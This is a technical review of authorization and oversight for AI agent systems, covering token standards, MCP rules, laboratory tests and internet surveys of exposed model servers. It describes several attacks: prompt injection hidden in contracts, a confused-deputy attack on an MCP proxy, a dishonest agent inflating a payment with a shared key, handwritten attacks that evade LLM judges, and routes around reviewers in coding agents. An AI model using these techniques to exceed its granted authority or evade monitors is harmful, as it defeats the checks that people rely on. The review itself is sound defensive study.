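### One token for a whole request

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF draft, takes a different approach to chains inside one organisation. It describes a *transaction token* that carries the identities of the user and the calling program, and the context of the request, through every service that handles the request. In the assistant, a token service could issue one when the employee's question arrives, and the gateway would receive her name in a form the runtime could not alter.

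Unlike the employee's login token, a transaction token works only inside the organisation's trust domain, so an outsider who obtained one could not use it on the company's public interfaces.

The restriction to one domain also prevents the outside assessor from using the company's tokens in its own systems. Prakash adds that the design has no rule for narrowing authority as it passes between services, so the last service receives as much as the first. The gateway would still have to apply the intersection itself. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes an extra field for an agent's attributes and operating limits, which could supply some of what the gateway needs. Both documents are drafts, and the main one will expire in January 2027 unless its editors renew it.

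### The Model Context Protocol's rule

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its July 2026 revision forbids the practice in the first row of the table. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token that the issuer did not intend for it, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. To call that service, the server needs a separate token from the service's authorization server.

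If the gateway were an MCP server in front of a cloud document service, the rule would bar it from forwarding the runtime's token to the cloud, so it would need a second token. But the rule does not limit how much authority the second token carries. A developer could comply by giving the gateway a single permanent token that opens every document in the cloud, which would put the gateway in the position of Hardy's compiler. A safe design also uses the second token, or a check in the gateway, to limit access to the documents the employee may read.

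A different confused deputy problem can arise when users grant permission. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a proxy that uses one fixed client name with an outside service. When a user first approves the proxy, the outside service stores a cookie so that it can skip the approval prompt next time. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens the link, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the prompt, and the attacker's client receives a code that it can exchange for access to the user's account. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each newly registered client before it contacts the outside service, but users then see more prompts.

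All these rules apply only where developers switch authorization on. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), part of the previous revision, makes it optional.

### Permissions that are too wide from the start

A *standing permission* is a permission that a service holds all the time, such as the assistant's access to folders A to D. An intruder who takes over the service gets everything the permission covers without waiting for an employee's request. Issuing a token for each request limits the intruder to the tokens that pass through while he is there. The company then depends on the token service for every question, and someone has to decide what access each kind of task needs.

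That decision is difficult for agents, which may discover what they need only after they have started. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, add that a token can fit an agent's plan exactly and still grant more access than the task requires. In their example, an agent preparing a report could process the approved records locally, or it could retrieve more data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the first plan needs fewer. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing a limited period of exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request. This makes the start slower and requires more approvals.

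An *unchecked audience* lets a token meant for one service work at others. If the audit store accepts every token with a valid signature from the company's issuer, it will accept one meant for the gateway. Each service can prevent this by checking that the token's audience matches its own name. The work is mostly administrative, since every service needs a distinct name and its callers have to request tokens for it by that name. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, lists the check among the MCP requirements that developers still widely omit, though it gives no figures.

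### Scope that widens on the way

Authority can also grow by accident as one system translates a permission into the terms of another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient, but the credential that the system issues says only "send mail". The mail service checks this credential correctly, and would just as correctly send the summary to Bob. Their condition for avoiding this is

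*α*(*ℰ*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the policy that the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. *ℰ* gives everything those controls would allow, and *α* translates the result back into the policy's vocabulary. Every translated effect must be among the effects ⟦*P*⟧ that the policy permits, which do not include a message to Bob.

Checking the condition requires an accurate description of what every tool can do, including what data it sends and to whom. The company has to write these descriptions and keep them current. A tool may start forwarding data to an outside service without changing its name or inputs, in which case an old permission will still appear to cover it.

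Error handling can also widen a scope. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports two cases from a commercial AI platform. In one, a proxy was supposed to limit each session to a single workspace. When that step failed, the proxy fell back to a general login, so users could reach resources outside their workspace. In the other, a program reported that a user had entered a workspace even though the step that applied the workspace's limits had failed. The audit record therefore showed a delegation that had never taken place.

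The engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the limiting step fails. This reduces availability somewhat, since a brief fault now stops people's work instead of going unnoticed. Neither case involved an attacker. Both cases come from one platform, and Tallam works for the company behind it, so they show that such faults occur in practice but not how often.

### Losing the originator, and repeating a request

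After several exchanges, the gateway may receive a token that identifies the last service but no longer shows where the request began. Jones and colleagues allow a token to list earlier actors, one nested inside another, but a service must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. The company therefore cannot use the standard list to refuse requests that passed through an untrusted agent.

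Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, write that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path over successive exchanges. They propose six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A full chain makes the token longer and reveals the names of internal services to every recipient, while a partial chain gives auditors less information.

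A sender-constrained token stops an outsider from replaying a captured request over their own connection. To stop duplicates from the rightful caller, the gateway can keep each request's identifier until the token expires and reject any repeat. If the gateway runs as several copies, they must all share these identifiers.

Honest programs repeat requests too. An agent that gets no reply to a purchase order may send it again without knowing whether the first one succeeded. Ordinary software gives both attempts the same identifier, so the shop can ignore the second. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead respond to the timeout with a new plan, such as splitting the order or using a different tool. The new attempt then has a new identifier, so the shop may fill both orders. Keeping the quantity reserved until somebody confirms the outcome of the first order prevents this, but it may block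 legitimate work.

### Authority that outlasts its reason

Suppose the employee leaves the sales department at 10:00, and the company withdraws her access to folder A. A gateway that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting one issued at 9:59 until it expires. If an agent makes *v* requests per second and the token has *T* seconds left, up to *v* × *T* requests can still succeed. At ten requests per second, that is 600 requests if the token has one minute left and 36,000 if it has an hour.

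Tallam describes a proposal by Parakhin to limit tokens by use instead of time. An agent must confirm its permission after every *n* operations, so it can perform at most *n* more after the permission is withdrawn, however fast it works. Parakhin reports 120 times fewer unauthorized operations, but the improvement depends on the settings. With *n* = 50 and the one-minute token above, there would be 12 times fewer, and the agent would have to contact the authorization server every five seconds.

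Exchanging tokens makes late revocation worse. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a single event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the employee's original token may therefore leave the runtime's token valid. The company can require that no new token expire later than the one it came from, but to cancel tokens early, it still needs a record of which token each one came from.

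The timing of the check also matters. A check when the task starts misses every later change. A check at each read stops further access, but only a check before delivery stops the assistant from returning an answer based on contracts it has already read. Later checks can waste work, because the assistant may have to discard a finished answer. No check can recall an answer the employee has already received.

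A related failure occurs when one agent gives a task to another and then stops or changes its plan. The second agent still has a valid token and may continue with work that is no longer wanted. The company can keep a graph of who delegated to whom and cancel every delegation below a given point. But two supervisors may share an agent, so cancelling one supervisor's delegation must not stop work for the other. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles this by keeping a shared agent's access in place while at least one independent path of authorization to it remains valid. Every delegation and cancellation has to reach the graph promptly, and an outage of the graph will cut off agents if the company chooses to block access when it can't check the graph.

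### Harmless permissions that combine

The subset rule limits what each branch of a task may do, but not what the branches do in total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who authorizes one purchase. Her agent delegates to two others and allows each to buy one item. Each stays within the original permission, but together they buy two. The system can avoid this by reserving the item for one agent in a single indivisible step before the purchase, so that the other can't buy one too. All the agents then have to use the same counter, which may slow them down.

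Counting is much easier than judging what information reveals in combination. For example, an employee may be allowed to read two competitors' contracts, but a letter to one competitor could expose the other's prices. Tallam describes a similar case in a company takeover, where one agent retrieves financial records and legal documents and another combines them into a summary for an analyst. Permission to read each source does not determine whether the analyst may see the summary.

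A rule can prohibit particular combinations, but somebody has to think of them in advance, and the system has to store every session's history. A broad rule also blocks harmless work, such as an employee reading several contracts to compare suppliers. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved and notes that it is older than AI, since it also arises with statistical databases and classified files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, likewise names limits on combined access as one of the two main gaps, along with enforcement when an agent calls a tool.

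### Harm within the permission

Even a perfect token doesn't stop its holder from misusing the access it grants. Suppose a contract in folder A contains a hidden instruction to report a notice period of 90 days instead of 30. Every authorization check succeeds, because the employee is allowed to read the contract, the retrieval process is genuine, and the token names the right folder, but the assistant still gives her a false answer.

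Surapani and colleagues regard prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an assistant uses the user's authority to act on text from an untrusted document. They would therefore base each decision on two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the information behind the request came from. The second record could keep an instruction in a contract from making the assistant send an email. It is less useful against a false notice period in the contract, because the assistant is supposed to base its answer on that document.

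Tallam treats the two problems as separate because a model that no text could mislead might still combine documents that the user is not allowed to combine. This division seems more useful for a designer, who would otherwise expect better tokens to solve both problems.

Restricting the form of a response does not remove the risk either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft may leave the company and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" is enough to release the draft, so the system also has to check that the source had the right to approve the release. If an authorized approver makes a bad decision, the remaining protection is to make the action reversible or have a second person review it.

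### Whether agents need a new model

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing OAuth standards provide the relevant building blocks but no consistent way to combine them. The draft would make every token distinguish the registered client, the person who authorized the action and the program carrying it out. It would also apply existing methods for tying tokens to keys. Surapani and colleagues also find nothing new in the underlying principles, but they think agents combine old problems in a way that current mechanisms do not address.

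Prakash wants a new token protocol because services cannot narrow the ordinary OAuth tokens they hold, and because each trust domain needs its own authorization server. Tallam goes further and argues that permission has to apply to the whole task. The usual access-control models evaluate each access separately, based on a person's role, attributes or relationships, so they cannot include a rule about what several accesses reveal together.

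Existing standards are enough to decide access to folder C correctly when a request stays inside one company. Token exchange can carry both identities, certificate-bound tokens can protect against token theft, and the gateway can calculate which permissions the two identities share. The case for something new is stronger when agents change their plans or combine results, but Tallam lists requirements and doesn't offer a working replacement.

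A token format alone cannot solve the problem of passing authority to another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. With each move from one category to the next, more of the controls are outside the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. The company behind the document assistant can cancel its own tokens at once, but it needs an agreement with the assessor's firm before it can rely on the firm to stop using information already obtained with those tokens.

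## What laboratory tests have found

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology attacked a permission as it passed through a chain of four AI agents handling an invented insurance claim. A Reimbursement Client starts the request, a Patient Agent sets out what the insurer may pay, a Hospital Agent validates the claim, and an Insurance Agent makes the final decision. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets separately built agents exchange messages and tasks.

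The Insurance Agent receives its request from the Hospital Agent, although the permission to pay came from the Patient Agent. It therefore has to check both that the Hospital Agent really sent the request and that the request stays within what the Patient Agent allowed. Donno and colleagues built four versions of the system, each with one more layer of checks than the last:

| Version | What it adds | Median security processing | Message size |
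|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; the bare workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Caller context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Authorization evidence | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The *caller context* is a short statement giving details about the agent making the current request, such as its name and the claim it is working on. The agent signs this statement with its own private key, and the receiver checks both the signature and the name.

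The *authorization evidence* travels along the whole chain. It contains a hash of the permission's details (the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and permitted action), the list of agents that have passed it on, an expiry time and a one-time number. A message authentication code protects all of this:

*tag* = MAC(*K*, evidence)

Every component that creates or checks evidence has the same secret key *K*.

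In C3, each agent also signs every request it sends. The signature covers the sender, receiver, time, a new one-time number, and hashes of the text and attached data.

Requests and evidence have separate replay checks because a dishonest Hospital Agent could claim the same payment twice without repeating a request. It would write a new request, with a new number and a valid signature, and attach the old permission as evidence. The Insurance Agent would accept the request's number but recognise the number in the evidence.

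### Fifteen attacks

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. These included impersonating a sender, altering the text of a request, adding an unauthorised agent to the chain, redirecting the permission to another destination, replaying old messages and presenting expired evidence. Five of the 15 changed different details of the permission, and the same hash comparison caught all five. The score of 14 depends on how finely the researchers divided the attacks, so it is not a detection rate.

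Donno and colleagues also repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The prototype rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 honest runs. The checks always return the same result for the same input, so the repetitions show that the software is consistent. The researchers do not treat them as an estimate of how often it would catch other attacks.

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added "approve reimbursement" to the permission that the Patient Agent passes to the Hospital Agent. The chain-checking code compares the agents' names, their order and the final destination, but it doesn't compare each agent's permissions with the next agent's, so it doesn't enforce attenuation. The researchers tested only this code. In the full system, an outsider couldn't make the same change without *K*, because the tag would no longer match.

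### From EUR 120 to EUR 9,000

A separate experiment gave the attacker *K*. The Hospital Agent needs this key for its ordinary work, so the researchers only had to make it dishonest. It then took three steps:

1. It changed the maximum payment from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 and computed a new hash of the permission.
2. It added its usual entry to the chain, from hospital to insurer, and computed a new tag with *K*.
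3. It wrote a new caller context and signed a new request with its own private key.

Every check passed, and the Insurance Agent accepted the request. A valid tag shows only that some holder of *K* made the evidence, and the Hospital Agent holds *K*.

Giving *K* to the Patient Agent alone would not work, because the Insurance Agent needs the same key to check a tag. The Patient Agent would have to sign the permission with a private key that only it holds, and the other agents would check the signature with the matching public key. The Hospital Agent could then read and forward the permission, but changing EUR 120 to EUR 9,000 would invalidate the signature. The prototype already has most of the parts for this. The Patient Agent signs its own caller context, which covers the patient, claim, coverage, plan and consent, but not the amount.

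The Hospital Agent couldn't reduce the limit to EUR 80 either if only the originator signed the permission. It would need to add its own signed restriction, and the Insurance Agent would have to check that each restriction is no wider than the one before. The prototype lacked this check when it accepted the widened permission. Donno and colleagues name macaroons as one format that could support the check, and note that the alternatives need more credentials, key management or policy enforcement. Signatures wouldn't help if the Patient Agent itself asked for EUR 9,000, or if the Hospital Agent vouched for a treatment that never took place.

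The document assistant would have the same weakness if its application, runtime and gateway shared one key to protect employees' reading rights. A hijacked runtime could add the payroll to an employee's rights and produce a valid tag.

The experiment used only four agents, all of which knew the chain in advance. The researchers installed the keys by hand and used synthetic health data. Each agent kept its list of used numbers in memory, so a restart would erase it. The researchers did not test duplicates arriving at the same moment or services running as several copies. The median time of 5.11 milliseconds (13.2 at the 95th percentile) covers only local processing in Python on one Windows computer. It excludes the network, TLS, storage and communication between processes, so a zoned system with a shared list of used numbers would be slower.

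### Tokens and a log that no attack reached

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) combines four controls. A sandbox isolates the code an agent runs. A second language model, the *judge*, compares each proposed tool call with the user's task and returns "allow" or "block". Agents carry short-lived tokens limited to their current subtask, and an append-only log records every call.

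The test set had 1,081 tool calls. Of these, 504 were legitimate, 457 came from prompt injection or poisoned documents, and 120 came from plugins that did more than they declared. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, used templates to generate the calls, and Ge checked about a tenth of them by hand.

Most of the tests covered only the judge. Five language models acting as the judge stopped 93.0% to 98.5% of the calls caused by injection or poisoning, but they also blocked 3.2% to 37.7% of legitimate calls. Malicious plugins were harder to catch because they also do what the user asked for.

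Only 100 calls went through all four layers. The system stopped 48 of 50 malicious calls and wrongly blocked 8 of 50 legitimate ones. The median delay was 980 milliseconds. The judge accounted for 966, the log for about 17 and the tokens for less than 0.1.

The experiment shows that tokens and a log add little delay, but it provides no evidence that they stop attacks. Every block came from the judge, and none of the 100 calls involved a stolen token or an attempt to rewrite the log. The program only added to the log, but stored it in an ordinary local file rather than write-once storage. Messages between agents used the same kind of authentication code as the insurance claim, so agents that share a key could probably forge each other's messages.

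False alarms would be a serious problem in daily use because most calls are legitimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are malicious. At GPT-4o-mini's rates on the English test set, the judge would stop about 95 attacks and 1,218 legitimate calls, so about 93% of its blocks would be mistakes. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a second opinion on calls that another model had blocked reduced the false alarm rate on that set from 12.3% to 6.7%. The two models together still stopped 92.6% of attacks, but the median delay rose to about three seconds.

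Ge assumes an attacker who does not know which judge is in use and does not adapt to it. This assumption seems to matter, because in a small extra test with 30 attacks written by hand to evade detection, GPT-4o-mini stopped 50% and two other judges stopped 63%. Attacks that claimed to come from someone in authority were the hardest to detect. The judges did much better on 100 attacks from InjecAgent, a test set built by other researchers, where two of them stopped 99% and 100%. But they saw each malicious call without the text that would normally surround it, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

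A newer model might judge better. Persuasive text cannot change the decision of a gateway that refuses any call outside a token's scope, but the experiment did not test such a gateway.

### What a permission setting changes

Developers often limit a coding agent by choosing a mode, such as one that asks before running commands. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured what these modes change. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. They worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each outcome in each of 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The participants are the agent, the user who approves its requests and, in some modes, a second model that reviews them.

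| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Outcomes needing only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, asks a reviewing model | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

Full Access in Codex added only two possible outcomes. Its main effect was to remove the second participant, which raised the share of possible outcomes the assistant could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

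OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with the built-in editor. The agent can still run shell commands and delegate to other agents, so it can produce every outcome that Build mode allows. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which prevents most of those outcomes.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A helper that Codex starts has the same authority as the main assistant, so it can also act alone. A required reviewer does add a check, but it may also have authority of its own. The reviewing model in Codex could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself. Chen and colleagues also found ways around some checks on individual commands, but these bypasses removed a required reviewer only where no sandbox limited what the command could then reach.

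These results mean that designers of a zoned system have to check every route to an outcome. For example, the document assistant's matrix forbids the runtime to write to the document store through the gateway, but the runtime can bypass this rule if somebody has also connected the store to the model servers as a shared drive.

The measurements show which outcomes are possible in particular versions of the software, not how often they happen or how much harm they do. Each outcome counts equally. Chen and colleagues read the source code and ran experiments in controlled environments, so they may have missed routes that could make more outcomes possible or reduce the number of participants needed. They also count a reviewer as a full participant even if that reviewer approves everything, and they cite Anthropic's finding that people accept most permission prompts.

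### A test that neither side can read

An assessor who sends test prompts to a company's runtime reveals them to the company, which could train its next model on them. The company, for its part, won't hand over its weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides send their secrets to a hardware enclave:

1. The enclave starts from public software, creates a key pair and issues an attestation that includes the public key.
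2. The model's owner checks the attestation and sends the encrypted weights. The assessor makes the same check and sends the encrypted test code and test data.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox and outputs a single overall result.
4. It publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that identifies the model and the test, and shuts down.
5. When a user later wants to use the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

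Without the last step, an operator could pass the test with one model and serve another. The fourth step needs care to implement. According to the text, the attestation covers the result, but the published pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would let someone attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues set six goals. Outsiders should be able to verify which model ran, which test ran and whether a later answer came from the tested model. The weights and test data should stay secret, anyone should be able to rebuild and inspect the test environment, and no data should remain between sessions. The paper argues that the design meets all six, though users might still extract information about the model through their prompts. The experiment tested whether ordinary benchmarks would run and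 at what cost, but included no attacks on the enclave.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in AWS Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each. They sent 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave | Same number of ordinary cores | GPU |
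|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer takes one second on the GPU and almost two minutes in the enclave. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches the figures for the ordinary processor. The enclave's figures give a ratio of about 48.

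Compression also makes test results weaker evidence of how the deployed model will behave. The design lets a company test a compressed model and deploy the full one. The enclave can attest that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and here their scores on the knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points.

Using Nitro Enclaves also concentrates trust in AWS. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the enclaves depend on AWS's own virtualization software. AWS therefore both runs the machines and vouches for them.

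### GPUs, commercial models and internal access

Later projects moved the same idea to GPUs. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The test ran in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in the local context. A 2024 forerunner with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2 and a five-row test, so neither side had much to protect.

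Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can use the network. Nothing runs until both sides approve it. Whoever starts the enclave has one extra power, the ability to switch it off.

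This protection assumes that the cloud provider and the hardware maker don't work together against the user. In the pilot, however, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the company with a reason to want the test prompts also ran the building that housed the enclave. This makes physical attacks on the hardware a greater concern, and the H100 is poorly protected against them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do encrypt those links, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

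Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 article on the H100, put the computing overhead below 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay with both models it tested, and advises operators to measure each model instead of assuming the same overhead for all of them.

The overhead also depends on whether a test records a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, recorded both in a test of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that protection added 33% to the running time, compared with about 7% for ordinary use of the same model. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave.

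The extra delay comes from how the recording tool works. For each token, a GPU normally replays a stored sequence of operations after a single instruction from the main processor. With the tool, the processor has to issue the operations one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt all the additional traffic. In one set of timings, a task took 0.45 seconds in ordinary use, 1.57 seconds with the tool, and 2.17 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. An assessor planning a similar test should therefore expect it to take nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tool.

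A genuine audit result can still mislead if a developer runs many audits and shows only the good ones. Imamura raises this problem for a related system that checks private source code inside an enclave and has not been tried on language models. The proposed remedy is for the recipient to specify in advance which audit it requires. A public log helps only if it records every run, and whoever controls the machine could shut down the enclave before a bad result leaves it.

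The assessor's software may also be vulnerable. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor in protected hardware, where it reads private files and answers only yes or no. A company could hide instructions to the auditor in those files. The signed transcript would preserve the instructions as evidence, but the auditor might already have given the wrong answer.

### Comparing the tests

| Study | Who wrote the attacks | Did the attacker adapt? | What separated the parts |
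|---|---|---|---|
| Donno and colleagues | The researchers | In one case, by using a key it legitimately held | Software identities on one computer |
| Ge | GPT-4o-mini, from templates; 100 from another team's set | No, apart from 30 handwritten evasions | An operating-system sandbox |
| Chen and colleagues | No fixed attacks; the researchers listed outcomes and looked for routes | Does not apply | Each product's own permissions and any sandbox |
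| Schnabl and colleagues | None | Does not apply | A hardware enclave |

None of the four had an attacker in one network zone try to reach another, and neither did the tests of *VeriWeave Govern*. They therefore did not test whether a default-deny matrix would contain an intruder in the runtime, although containment is the main reason to build zones.

An attacker can keep rewording a request until a judge accepts it, so the 96% success rate against fixed attacks probably overstates the protection. Rewording doesn't help against a digital signature, so the attacker has to find somebody who holds the key or a detail that the signature doesn't cover. The Hospital Agent succeeded because the shared key gave it both.

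Each of these results comes from a single team, and the delegation experiment is too recent for much follow-up. The enclave tests come closest to having been repeated, since separate projects have run model tests on Nitro Enclaves, an H100 and eight H200s. These tests are good evidence that the method works in practice, but they do not show that it withstands attack. The EUR 9,000 result is convincing without repetition because it follows from how a shared key works. The judge's success rate needs to be tested again, with attacks written by people who know which model they have to fool.

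## What surveys of running systems have found

A default-deny system refuses requests from unknown users, and anyone can test from outside whether a model server does this. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public IPv4 internet daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days lost to faults. They looked for servers on port 11434, Ollama's default port, and counted only those that returned their list of models without asking for credentials. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last.

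Users can expose an Ollama server by following setup instructions. A fresh installation accepts connections only from its own machine. But the standard command for running Ollama's official Docker image, a ready-made package, opens the server to every network the machine is on, and tutorials often tell users to change a setting, which has the same effect.

### Counting exposed model servers

Over the year, Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses, more than nine times as many as on the last day, and 26.4% of them appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Both figures are running totals, so they do not show how many servers were open at once, and they may count one server several times if its address changes.

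An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, scanned every port and found more than a quarter of its 10,600 servers on non-default ports. It also sent each server two harmless questions, such as "What is your purpose?", and only about 1,500 answered either. A server that responds to a scan may have no model installed or be too slow to be much use to a stranger.

| Survey | Period | Count | Main blind spots |
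|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Daily, February 2025 to February 2026 | 16,059 addresses on the last day; 152,137 in total | Other ports, IPv6, whether the models answer prompts |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published in 2026 | 175,108 hosts in total; a persistent core of about 23,000 | How many hosts lack authentication |
| Censys | Undated | 10,600 servers, of which 1,500 answered a prompt | How long servers stay exposed |

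IPv6, the newer and much larger address system, is harder to search. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed one exposed Ollama server among devices at the edges of networks. These devices are mostly routers, which rarely run models, and according to the study, the result does not show that exposure on IPv6 is negligible.

All these scans miss servers behind firewalls or password-protected proxies, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of Ollama servers is exposed. They also provide little information about vLLM and other serving programs, which have different defaults. A server with an open port has not necessarily been breached, and it may hold nothing valuable.

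SentinelLABS rates exposed servers that can call tools as the most serious risk, and reports that 48% of hosts advertise this ability. With Ollama, this shows only that a model can request an action, because the program that sends the prompt, not the server, normally supplies and runs the tools.

Very few operators seem to patch a server that they leave running. Xu and colleagues picked five known flaws and tracked the addresses running versions older than the fix. By the end of the year, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these servers had upgraded at the same address. For an authentication flaw fixed in version 0.12.4, the share of outdated servers still fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. Some of those that disappeared may have upgraded and moved to another address, and an old version does not prove that an attacker could exploit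 the flaw in that set-up.

Because servers appear and disappear quickly, Xu and colleagues expect safer defaults and warnings from hosting companies to achieve more than contacting operators one by one. Ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of their observations.

### How MCP servers accept and store credentials

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Fudan University, is the largest academic survey of authentication on live Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. The team found candidate servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 that replied correctly, 41% offered their tools without authentication, 29% accepted a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth. The study appeared in May 2026, but some of its data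 is probably older, since one flaw it reports has a 2025 identification number.

Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, a company's customer database intended for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of them, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server. The confused deputy attack on an MCP proxy starts with such a registration. The 119 are not typical of all 2,428 OAuth servers, because the team chose only servers that advertised dynamic client registration. It also had to leave out 316 servers because strict company access controls kept the testers out, so the best-protected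 servers were the least likely to be tested.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. Those servers may include some protected by fixed keys, so the 91.8% should be compared with the figure of about 70% from Zhou and colleagues at Fudan, rather than their 41%. The samples also differ because Padilla searched code-sharing sites and MCP directories as well as scan databases. Two samples drawn by the same team would probably differ too, since 41.6% of the servers in one of Padilla's runs were gone three days later.

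Hosting platforms can change these figures without any effort from developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by Smithery, an MCP platform, allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its own OAuth check in front of every server. The 35% seems to come from a small sample, because the study describes only seven open servers.

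A probe over the network cannot show where a server keeps its own keys, so the closest evidence is second-hand and comes from published code and files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. Neither study measured how running servers store credentials, since a company could run the same open-source code and keep its keys in a vault.

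### Mutual TLS on a university network

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual TLS in Practice*, recorded encrypted connections at the border of a US university's network from May 2022 to March 2024. About 1.2 billion of them used mutual TLS, and its share of all TLS connections rose from 2.0% to 3.6%.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key only if services reject expired ones. Dong and colleagues found successful connections using client certificates that had expired about 1,000 days before the researchers first saw them. Apple had issued 337 of the 339 certificates in one group, and devices were using them to connect to Apple's own servers. Apple may have had a reason to accept them, such as keeping old devices working.

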